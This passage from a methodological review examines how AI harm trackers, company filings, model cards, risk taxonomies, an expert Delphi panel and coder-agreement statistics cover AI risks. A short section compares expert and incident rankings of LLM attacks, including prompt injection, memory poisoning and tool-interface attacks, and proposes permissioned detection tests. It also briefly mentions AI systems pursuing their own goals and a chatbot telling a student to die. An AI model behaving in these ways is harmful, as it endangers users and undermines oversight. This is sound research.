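The largest comparison so far is *Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026. It merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US securities regulator, the SEC. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, it checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

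In 950 cases (50%), the company did not disclose the risk type before the incident or in its next filing. It disclosed the risk type both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only before the incident in the remaining seven. The undisclosed share depends somewhat on how strict the match is. It falls to 42% if the match uses the repository's seven broad domains instead of 24 subdomains, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

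Coverage varied widely by kind of harm. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

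The trackers recorded these incidents but the filings omitted them, mostly because filings are written for investors. The SEC requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and damage to Turkish journalism may never cost Alphabet much. A harm's absence from company filings therefore doesn't show that it is unimportant.

The comparison also leaves out three quarters of the 9,001 incidents (6,771), because they involved no company registered with the SEC. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those matched to a registered company, since often nobody knows whose system a fraudster used. The 50% therefore applies to incidents at large listed companies, not to AI harms in general.

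Finding what trackers miss would require reversing the search, by starting with harms that companies admit to having experienced and looking for them in the trackers. The researchers' coding already separates these admissions from hypothetical warnings, but there may be few admissions, because companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

### Model cards and research

A model card is a document in which developers describe an AI model and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected about 460,000 of them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 14% (64,116) had a section related to risk, and almost 53,000 of those sections contained only the template's request to fill in the details. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards with distinct text.

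Rao and colleagues compared the risks in the cards with 967 risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository had gathered from research, and with 869 AIID incidents. The table shows the percentage of each source's risks or incidents that fall in each category. The researchers' figure in the first row was calculated by subtracting their other figures from 100.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | AIID incidents |
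|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system safety and failures | 81 | about 40 | 51 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

The percentages measure different things. A row in AIID is an event, while a row in the repository is a published idea. The developers' column includes duplicates, so if a thousand people copy a warning along with a popular model, it counts a thousand times.

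The tracker probably undercounts socioeconomic and environmental harms. These harms make up 18% of the risks in research but 4% of incidents, a gap Rao and colleagues attribute to the harms being slow, hard to trace and unlikely to make the news. Part of the gap may also arise because researchers write about harms that haven't happened yet. More incident reports could not help separate these two explanations, but labour and electricity statistics could.

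Malicious use shows the reverse pattern, making up 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' risks. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot among experts. That is fair for developers, though a model card mainly describes how a model performs, and its author can't foresee every fraud. AIID surely undercounts malicious use, even if deepfake scams make good news stories. It had only 21 incidents of deepfake investment fraud in a year when Americans made thousands of complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. The share of AIID incidents that involve malicious use may still be too high or too low.

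Within the privacy and security row, leaks of personal information make up similar shares of the risks in research (6%) and of incidents (7%), but security vulnerabilities and attacks make up 6% of the risks and 1% of incidents. A difference in purpose is a likely cause of this gap, since engineers report software flaws to specialist databases, and a flaw that nobody has exploited isn't yet an AIID incident.

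### An expert ranking of security risks

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) draws mainly on those specialist databases. OWASP is a non-profit whose lists of security risks many software teams follow, and Lambros and Wilson help to lead its list for large language models (LLMs). About 29 practitioners had rated 20 candidate risks by importance, and Lambros and Wilson checked the resulting ranking against 6,639 labelled incidents. Of these, 95% came from databases of software vulnerabilities and the rest from AIAAIC. Three language models sorted the incidents, and a statistical model adjusted the counts for the language models' errors.

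The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval is wide partly because the data could rank only 17 of the 20 risks. It is consistent with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement, so the result doesn't show that the experts are wrong. Five large mismatches are more informative than the overall score.

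| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false data in an AI agent's memory) | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through the interfaces that connect models to tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons, such as for deepfakes | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

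Lambros and Wilson think prompt injection ranks low in the data because developers defend against it, so few attacks both succeed and become public. If so, both rankings could be correct, because the experts rated how much the risk matters and the records show how often someone reported it. An attack that leaks data might also be recorded under "information disclosure", which ranks near the top of both lists.

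The disagreement is clearest for misinformation, where Lambros and Wilson put the probability that the two rankings conflict at 99%. This may be partly because the experts were ranking weaknesses in software, which don't include things like a fake video of a politician. Misinformation also overlaps with two other categories, so one deepfake could belong to any of the three. Most of the signal comes from the small AIAAIC part of the data, where nobody had checked how often the labels were right. For 16 of the 20 risks, the model had to rely on the assumption that the classifiers found only about 1% of relevant cases in that part, which scales up a few records by a large and very uncertain factor. Misinformation's second place is therefore weak evidence that the experts underrate it.

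Lambros and Wilson replaced the classifiers with other models and found that the order of the incident ranking hardly changed, so that ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of classifier. They also call the expert ranking "robust", which these tests don't support because they can't show that the experts ranked the risks correctly or that the databases cover them evenly.

Lambros and Wilson say there are few public records of memory poisoning and attacks through tool interfaces because these threats are so new. If they are right, reports of poisoning should increase as more companies use agents with long-term memory. If reports don't increase, either the defences work, the experts overrated the threat, or victims aren't noticing the attacks. Researchers could help rule out the last possibility by planting harmless false entries in a few companies' systems, with their permission, and counting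 how many their staff detect.

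## Checking the coverage of literature reviews and risk taxonomies

Rao and colleagues needed a list of risks from published research to argue that AIID has too few socioeconomic harms. They used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is a literature review, and reviews have coverage problems of their own. Reviewers miss or exclude documents through their choices of where to search, which search terms to use, which languages and types of document to accept, and when to stop reading, and any taxonomy based on the review will have the same gaps.

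### How documents drop out

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes its methods in enough detail for a reader to follow each choice. The team looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. By March 2026 they had 74, which together listed 1,725 risks.

The search began in April 2024 with Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. Reports by governments, charities and trade unions mostly appear elsewhere. The search returned only documents whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI, a term for a classification ("framework", "taxonomy" or "review") and a term for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). A paper on types of injustice in automated welfare decisions could have none of these terms in those fields. A reviewer can check for such omissions by collecting ten relevant documents from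 other sources and counting how many the search terms would have found.

The reviewers accepted only English documents because they lacked the resources to retrieve and translate others. Documents from non-English-speaking countries could still qualify if they were in English, and the 74 accepted include a 2024 framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee.

The rules on scope may exclude more work about poorer countries than the language rule does. Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single location, sector or category of risk, as well as theses and book chapters. An English-language study of AI in Kenyan lending would be excluded for both its location and its sector. An American study of similar problems could be included if its authors presented it as a study of AI in general, which researchers in rich countries may find easier to do. These rules make sense for a general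 taxonomy, but under them a local harm is included only if a general framework already covers it.

The next losses come from screening. The search, citations and early expert suggestions produced 17,288 unique records, and the reviewers screened 7,945 of them. They used software that learns from their decisions and ranks the most promising records first. They stopped once they had read a minimum number of records and found 50 irrelevant ones in a row, which left 9,343 records (54%) unscreened.

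If 50 records drawn at random were all irrelevant, up to about 6% of the 9,343 records, or 560, could still be relevant. The procedure therefore depends on the software ranking the records well. The reviewers had picked four key papers as a test, and the first model ranked one of them several thousand places below the point where they would have stopped reading. They blamed a bug and switched to a second model, which put the paper among its first two suggestions.

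That was a good check, but it used papers the reviewers already knew. Software trained on typical documents is most likely to misjudge unusual ones, so a stronger test would add a few relevant documents with different vocabulary and see how high the software ranks them. Reading unscreened records at random is much less efficient. Even if a reviewer read 300 and found nothing relevant, up to about 93 relevant documents could remain.

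The table shows how the 74 documents reached the repository.

| Route | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 28% |
| Following citations to and from those documents | 13 | 18% |
| Suggestions from experts | 40 | 54% |

More than half of the documents came from suggestions, many of them made after the original review through a public form or by people whose frameworks were already included. Suggestions can recover documents that a search misses, but they favour work that people in the same professional circles have read. The companion review, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, also combined database searches with suggestions from 104 experts. If both reviews lack work from some region, that is weak evidence that no such work exists.

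The later additions give an estimate of how much the first round missed. The repository's list appears to be in order of addition. If so, at least eight of the 31 documents added after the first round date from 2023 or earlier, including a 2018 review of research on artificial general intelligence that is now among the 20 most cited documents in the collection. The first round therefore found at most 43 of 51 eligible documents (84%), and the database search alone found at most 21 (41%). Both percentages are lower if other eligible documents are still missing.

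### Who shaped the MIT taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues give countries only for the first authors of the 20 most cited documents. The United States, the UK and China have five each, Germany and Australia two each, and Turkey one. None of these authors worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. China accounts for a quarter of this list but 6% of AIAAIC's incidents, presumably because Chinese researchers often publish in English while Chinese newspapers mostly don't.

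Companies that build AI employed seven of the 20 first authors, and Google DeepMind alone accounts for four of the documents. One of those four, a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues, became the starting point for the repository's categories. The reviewers, who worked in the United States, Australia and Belgium, sorted risks into Weidinger's six areas and revised the categories until every relevant risk fit. They ended up with seven domains, six of which closely follow Weidinger's. The seventh covers failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals.

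Starting from an existing framework saves time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it imposes a particular perspective. A team that started from a taxonomy of workers' grievances might have produced several labour domains instead of two or three labour-related subdomains. Slattery and colleagues also note that one person coded each risk, that nobody outside the team has tested whether the categories are easy to apply consistently, and that the repository doesn't measure how likely or severe a risk is.

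### Two other ways to build a taxonomy

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) reviews 172 computing papers and sorts harms into five main types. One of these, quality-of-service harm, covers systems that work worse for some groups than for others, such as a speech recogniser that fails Amharic speakers. In the MIT taxonomy, the same problem is only one of 24 subdomains, "unequal performance across groups".

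In a literature review like the one by Shelby, who worked at Google Research, and colleagues, the reviewers and the researchers whose papers they read decide what counts as a harm. A person harmed by an algorithm can influence the result only if a researcher has already written about the case. Shelby and colleagues' categories are probably good for describing harms that interest computing researchers. Slattery and colleagues coded the taxonomy and found 10 of their own 24 subdomains in it, but none from their domain on system failures.

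In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) started from incidents instead. AIAAIC issued an open call in 2023, and more than 25 volunteers joined a working group that met at least every two weeks. They drew on over 1,500 AIAAIC records, earlier taxonomies, an email survey of about 50 people who used the records, and feedback from outside experts. The taxonomy has nine types of harm, such as psychological and environmental harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

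This process was more open than a literature review, but it still wasn't global. Twelve of the 16 authors worked in Europe, three in North America and one in India. They name four human rights documents as influences, three of them European and one from the United Nations. The records they worked from were heavily American. An open call in English for unpaid work over many months will mostly attract people with spare time and an existing interest in the subject.

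The group tested its draft in nine rounds between February and April 2024, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. Roughly 26 annotations per incident is enough to expose confusing definitions and disagreements between coders. The test was much weaker at finding missing categories, because that depends on the number of different incidents. If a kind of harm makes up 2% of the records, a random sample of 39 has a 45% chance of containing no example of it (0.98^39). The group chose some incidents because they clearly differed from one another, which should have helped, but only with harms already in the records. Abercrombie and colleagues say nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy.

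### The Delphi panel

Another way to judge which risks matter is to ask experts directly. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers before each round after the first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. On average, the panel gave 18 of the MIT taxonomy's 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy.

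The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% of them were from Europe or North America. These regions have about 15% of the world's people, so their representation ratio is a little over 5 (79 / 15), while the ratio for everyone else is about 0.25 (21 / 85). Population is arguably the wrong baseline, since the study was meant to reflect expert opinion. The number of AI risk experts in each region would be the right one, but nobody seems to have counted them. The ratio still matters to a government in Africa or Asia that wants to use the ranking to set its own priorities.

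Recruitment probably contributed to the skew. The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two channels produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. Other experts volunteered or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, so losing benefits because of an algorithm wouldn't qualify someone. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

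The experts also rated a risk's severity only if they said they knew about that risk, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. If the regional split was the same for each risk, the one with 34 raters had about seven from outside Europe and North America. Seven is too few to show whether experts elsewhere see that risk differently.

Suppose experts from Europe and North America put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 12%, and experts elsewhere put it at 20%. The panel's average would be 0.79 × 12 + 0.21 × 20, or 13.7%. Weighting the regions by population would give 18.8%. The gap between the two averages depends on how much the regions disagree, so a study like this should publish results by region even when the groups are small.

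### What a count of mentions measures

It is tempting to treat the number of documents that mention a risk as a sign of how serious or common it is. Slattery and colleagues report these figures for their seven domains:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | 77% | 19% |
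| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | 5% |

Apart from ties, the domains rank by number of subdomains. Part of the reason is that a document has more ways to mention a domain with six subdomains than one with two. If the taxonomy grouped disinformation with misinformation instead of under misuse, the misinformation domain would move up the table even though the documents hadn't changed.

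The documents also aren't independent, because authors borrow categories from one another and some publish several versions of the same framework. Twelve of the 74 documents mention unequal performance across groups, but three of those 12 are by Weidinger and colleagues. The low total doesn't show that such failures are rare, because people who speak languages that AI systems handle badly may be less likely to write general frameworks in English.

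The Delphi results show that how often documents mention a risk has little to do with how important the panel judged it. Only 21% of documents mention competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The panel rated it tied for most severe with dangerous capabilities (26% of documents) and with cyberattacks and weapons (60%). Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of documents, more than any other subdomain, but wasn't among the panel's five most severe risks.

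Neither source measures how often harms occur. A framework can list a risk that has never caused harm, and the panel was making forecasts. Mention counts do show how often general frameworks cover each topic, which can help someone find neglected ones. For example, risks from AI systems interacting with one another appear in 7% of documents, although companies increasingly use systems that interact this way.

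Severity ratings also depend on the categories of harm available. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have had concerns the severity scale didn't fully capture. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but had no separate area for psychological harm, which could explain some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top of the scale than a gradual social change. An expert survey can therefore undervalue slow harms, much as an incident database does.

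### How a taxonomy can reinforce its own gaps

AIAAIC's taxonomy comes largely from its own records, and its designers plan to revise it when the records change significantly. They also want people to use it to label incidents and report new ones. This is circular, because a harm missing from the records may get no category. Contributors are then less likely to look for it, and an editor who receives a case has to file it under a label meant for something else. When the designers next revise the taxonomy, the records still seem to show that the harm doesn't occur.

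Suppose two kinds of harm each occur 1,000 times a year, and a tracker records 5% of the first and 1% of the second, giving 50 records and 10 records. Its editors then create a category for the first kind, and contributors who search under that name double the share recorded to 10%. The next year, the tracker adds 100 records of the first kind and 10 of the second. The ratio has risen from 5:1 to 10:1, although the two harms are still equally common.

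The MIT taxonomy came from documents rather than incidents, but people now use it to sort almost every other kind of evidence. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies it to AIID's records, Allaham and colleagues applied its domains to news articles, and *Whose Risks Count?* applied its subdomains to company filings. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that classified over 1,000 governance documents by risk, among other things. The Delphi panel rated the taxonomy's 24 subdomains, in a study led by several of the people who had created them. If a harm has no clear place in the taxonomy, readers could see agreement across all of these sources that it is unimportant.

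Some of the same people also worked on several of these projects. McGregor, who founded AIID, and Golpayegani, who co-wrote AIAAIC's taxonomy, both co-authored the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors served on its panel. Agreement between the projects is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people had run them, though such overlap is not improper in a small field.

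Adding a category can break the circle. The MIT tracker's harm scale has ten categories based on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added three more: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The risk taxonomy has also grown, from the 23 subdomains listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) to 24. The new subdomain is almost certainly risks from interacting AI systems, since all five documents that mention them date from 2024 or 2025.

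Changing the categories makes it harder to compare years, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If editors start using a new category in 2025 and leave older records alone, the harm it covers will seem to have begun that year. Editors need to recode the older records, or at least a random sample of them, and keep the original labels so that others can see what changed.

It is also hard to know when a taxonomy is complete. Slattery and colleagues revised theirs until it fitted the risks they had collected, so the good fit is little evidence that it covers risks they hadn't collected. New documents are a fairer test. The Delphi panel was already using 24 subdomains in September 2025. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine more frameworks, with about 200 new risk categories, were added that December. There were still 24 subdomains the following March.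 This suggests that the taxonomy covers most of the broad kinds of risk in this literature. It is weaker evidence about other literatures, because the nine frameworks were also in English and came from suggestions.

A stronger test is to ask people who have never seen the taxonomy, such as content moderators in Nairobi or benefit claimants in Rotterdam, to sort short descriptions of harms into their own groups. If their groups repeatedly cut across the taxonomy's categories, the taxonomy probably misses distinctions that matter to them.

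### Whether reading only English changes the conclusions

Evidence from medicine is somewhat reassuring about English-only reviews. Morrison and colleagues (2012) examined studies of how language restrictions affect meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, and found no evidence of systematic bias in conventional medicine. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2020) removed the non-English publications from 59 reviews by Cochrane, a medical review network, reanalysed them, and concluded that the omissions made little difference to the findings.

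In conservation research, however, leaving out non-English studies reduces coverage. Amano and colleagues screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages other than English for *Tapping into Non-English-Language Science for the Conservation of Global Biodiversity* (2021). They found 1,234 studies of whether conservation measures work, compared with 4,412 in English. Adding the non-English studies increased the geographical area covered by 12–25% and the number of species by 5–32%, although these studies tended to have weaker designs.

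The two sets of results are compatible because medical and conservation reviews address different questions. Medical reviews usually estimate the average effect of a treatment, which should be fairly similar in Germany and Japan. If 90 English trials show an average improvement of 10 points and 10 trials in other languages show 12, leaving out the second group changes the overall average only from 10.2 to 10. Conservation reviews often assess what works for a certain species in a certain place. If the only study of a frog species is in Portuguese, an English-only review will have no information about that species.

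Whether the medical or the conservation case is the better comparison for AI harms depends on the claim. A list of broad kinds of risk is more like the medical case, because frameworks repeat one another and one more document rarely adds anything fundamental. For example, misinformation will be on the list even if the reviewers don't read Indonesian. Claims about who suffers which harms, where and how often are more like the conservation case, and these are the claims governments most need to set priorities.

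AI harms, like conservation, depend heavily on local conditions. A welfare algorithm, for example, does damage through one country's benefit rules. Slattery and colleagues describe a test in which AI driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. When the two kinds of model shared a road, they blocked it in 77.5% of scenarios, even though they had the same goal. Reviewers could list "lack of coordination between AI systems" without reading any Indian sources and still not know that this particular failure was possible.

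The language barrier may also be a bigger problem for AI harms than for medicine. Medical researchers have strong career reasons to publish important trials in English, but a Dutch auditor or a Brazilian court does not, and either may be the only one to have documented a harm. Weak study designs limited the value of some of Amano's non-English papers, but they matter less when the question is only whether a harm exists.

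No study seems to have tested this directly for AI risk taxonomies, but a small test would take little work. A team could repeat the MIT search in Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese, relax the rule against single-country documents, and code the first 20 eligible results. If none needed a new subdomain, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such documents would need one. The team should also count the places, institutions and groups of victims that are absent from the English documents. If the conservation comparison is right, this count will be high even if no document needs a new subdomain.

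## Testing whether different coders classify the same incident alike

A taxonomy can have a category for every harm and still give unreliable counts, because two people may put the same incident in different categories. Researchers call this sorting "coding", and the people or language models who do it "coders". Inter-annotator agreement is how consistently coders working independently give the same labels. When agreement is low, an apparent rise in some kind of harm may be due only to a change of coders.

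### How to run the test

1. **Draw a sample of records.** A random sample works for common labels. A label that fits 1% of records would fit only one or two in a random sample of 150, so add extra records for rare labels and for languages other than English, and note how many you added.
2. **Code them blind.** Two or more coders use the same sources and rules, without seeing each other's labels or a model's. Let them answer "can't tell", and ask them to save the sentence that supports each label.
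3. **Measure agreement for each label**, before the coders discuss anything.
4. **Inspect the disagreements.** Tabulate which labels the coders confused and reread those records.
5. **Revise the rules**, for example by adding a definition or saying which of two similar labels takes priority.
6. **Test again on new records.** Rules written to settle old disagreements will naturally fit the records that caused them.

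### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of records on which two coders give the same answer. It is easy to understand but can be very misleading for rare labels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* sorts the responses to AI incidents, such as lawsuits and product withdrawals, into 32 types. Two annotators independently labelled the same 300 records, with these results for the type "conflict of interest protections":

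| | Annotator 2 applied the label | Annotator 2 did not |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 applied the label | 1 | 2 |
| Annotator 1 did not | 7 | 290 |

The annotators gave the same answer on 291 of 300 records, or 97%. But of the ten records that at least one annotator gave the label, only one got it from both. A coder who never used the label would have agreed with annotator 1 on 99% of records.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

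kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator 1 applied the label to 3 of the 300 records (1%) and annotator 2 to 8 (2.67%). If they had scattered their labels at random at those rates, they would both have applied it to 0.01 × 0.0267, or 0.03%, of records, and both withheld it from 0.99 × 0.9733, or 96.36%. Chance agreement is therefore 96.39%, and

kappa = (0.9700 − 0.9639) / (1 − 0.9639) = 0.17.

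These annotators had a kappa of about one sixth, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and negative values are worse than chance.

A rare label can still have a high kappa. The same annotators applied "environmental impact management" to exactly the same ten records, which gives a kappa of 1. But kappa is imprecise for rare labels. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around the conflict of interest label's kappa of 0.17 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the test doesn't show whether people can apply that label consistently.

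Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the same example, the annotators disagreed on 9 of 300 records, or 3.00%. Their 600 answers included 11 that applied the label and 589 that didn't, so two answers picked at random would differ 3.61% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 3.00/3.61, or 0.17, the same as kappa after rounding. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with more than two coders, missing answers and ordered scales. On a severity scale, for instance, it can give a disagreement between "negligible" and "catastrophic" more weight than one between neighbouring levels.

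The Jaccard index measures agreement on records that can have several labels. It divides the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder chooses "lawsuit", "fine" and "apology" and the other chooses "lawsuit", "fine" and "recall", they share two labels out of four, so the index is 0.5. Labels that neither coder chose don't raise the score, but the index doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

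### What the tests have found

Over all 32 types in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 and a Jaccard index of 0.66, but they gave identical sets of labels to only 81 of the 300 records (27%). Exact matches are less common because the annotators applied about four labels per record and every label had to match, whereas kappa also counts each label that both annotators left off as agreement. The 27% is the most relevant figure for someone looking for incidents with a particular combination of responses.

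Neither kappa nor the Jaccard index shows how disagreement affects totals. For "testing and auditing", annotator 2 applied the label to all 43 records that annotator 1 chose and to 14 more, making the second total about a third higher. This suggests that annotator 2 interpreted the label more broadly, which a clearer definition might fix. For "denial and defensive-based actions", the totals were almost the same, at 32 and 30, but only 20 records were in both sets. A chart of these totals would look reliable even though about a third of the records counted would change with the annotator.

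The researchers gave the annotators and the model the same instructions, which included only the names of the 32 types, not their definitions. The results therefore show how consistently people interpret the names. Coders with the definitions might agree more often.

#### Harms and causes

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, tested how well two coders agreed on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for its main cause. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking incidents in which serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The researchers therefore treat all their findings about causes as provisional.

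One of their examples suggests why causes are harder to code. In 2025 a weapons detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. News reports described what happened to the student, so the harm is fairly clear. The researchers coded the main cause as an unreliable system, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded. Another coder could reasonably choose the missing check as the main cause, and the rules allow only one.

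The coders had most trouble telling violations of social norms from breaches of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. They recorded norm violations as the most common cause, with 398 incidents, compared with 227 for breaches of regulations. Reclassifying 86 norm violations as breaches of regulations would reverse that order. The finding that failures of deployment and oversight outnumber technical failures, by 779 to 196, is more reliable. Norm violations and breaches of regulations are both in the larger group, so confusing them doesn't change its total.

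#### Experience with AIID

Paeth and colleagues describe a longer effort to get coders to agree. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed its AI harm taxonomy partly to reduce variation between annotators. By 2024, annotators had applied it to 214 AIID incidents. The team repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedure, and added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the essential details. These changes reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

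Coders' experience with the subject may matter as much as the coding rules. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents with three coders, whose classifications had an average Jaccard index of 0.71. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. The test covered only five incidents, so it is more useful for finding unclear instructions than for measuring agreement.

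### Why coders disagree

Some reports contain too little detail to code. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents involving children (8.4%), the available reporting didn't support any category of harm to the child. If coders aren't allowed to answer "can't tell", they have to guess, and will often guess differently. A dataset should include the share of "can't tell" answers by country, since it is likely to be highest where few journalists followed up on the incidents.

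Coders disagree about intangible harms even when the report is detailed. The CSET taxonomy requires a tangible harm to involve observable injury, loss or damage. An intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, so coders struggle to tell whether it happened or merely could have. One AIID incident concerns reports that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. One coder might record damage to democracy, while another might record no harm because no viewer was clearly worse off. More facts might not settle this, so coders need a rule for which answer to give.

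Coders can also disagree about whether AI caused the harm, because they have to judge what would have happened without the AI. AIID's other main taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, lets annotators mark a cause as "known" or "potential" and save the relevant text and their reasoning. An analyst can then report a range, from the number of known causes to the number of known and potential causes combined.

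Coders need to agree on what counts as one incident before they can agree on labels. AIID can list a disinformation campaign as well as a single video from it, and a coder may judge the campaign by its worst video or by its overall effect. Most tests understate this problem because both coders receive the same ready-made records. In a fuller test, coders would read a set of articles and decide how many incidents the articles describe.

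Paeth and colleagues point out that annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. In another AIID incident, Facebook produced an offensive translation of a post about the Thai king's birthday ceremony. Insulting the king is a serious crime in Thailand, so a Thai coder might see a legal danger to whoever posted the text, while a coder in Ohio might see an embarrassing glitch. Two coders from Ohio would probably agree, so their kappa would be high even though both had missed the most important fact. At least one coder should therefore know the law and customs of the country where the incident happened.

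### How coding errors distort counts

Errors in a large database usually don't cancel out, because coders have far more chances to wrongly add a rare label than to wrongly leave it off.

A coder's sensitivity is the share of records deserving a label that the coder labels, and specificity is the share of the remaining records that the coder correctly leaves unlabelled. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records concern a certain harm, and a coder has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The coder correctly labels 90 of the 100 records that concern the harm and wrongly labels 3% of the other 9,900, or 297. The recorded share is therefore 387 records, or 3.87%, which is almost four times the true share, and fewer than a quarter of the labelled records concern the harm.

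The same coder would record the share of a common harm fairly accurately. If the true share were 40%, the recorded share would be 37.8%. This coder's table of harms would therefore exaggerate the rare ones and slightly understate the most common.

False positives also make trends look weaker than they are. If the true share of the rare harm doubled from 1% to 2%, the recorded share would rise only from 3.87% to 4.74%, an increase of 22%.

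If sensitivity and specificity are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87, or 1%.

The formula is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the analyst assumed a specificity of 98%, the corrected share would be 2.1%. At 96%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. By checking 300 records that don't deserve the label, the analyst could estimate a specificity of 97% only to within about two percentage points, so the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 4,500 such records.

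The formula also assumes that the coder makes errors at the same rate in every group being compared. If specificity is lower for one country or year, applying the same correction to every group will create a false difference. Measuring sensitivity and specificity also requires knowing the right answers, which is a problem when experts disagree about them. Even a perfect correction fixes only the totals. It can't show which of the 387 records are wrong or account for harms that never entered the database.

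For a rare harm, it is usually better to have a person read every record that got the label. Reading 387 reports would take a few days and remove nearly all the false positives. The ten missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 9,613 records.

The conflict of interest label shows how much missed cases can matter. The language model in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* applied it to six of 6,893 records. Annotator 2 agreed with all six and found two more among the 294 sampled records without the label. At that rate, the full set would contain about 47 more. This estimate is very rough because it is based on two cases from a sample that wasn't fully random, but the true total could easily be several times six.

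### Coding by language models

Software now labels every entry in AIM and the MIT AI Incident Tracker because people don't have time to read thousands of reports. Researchers usually check such software by comparing a sample of its labels with those of human coders.

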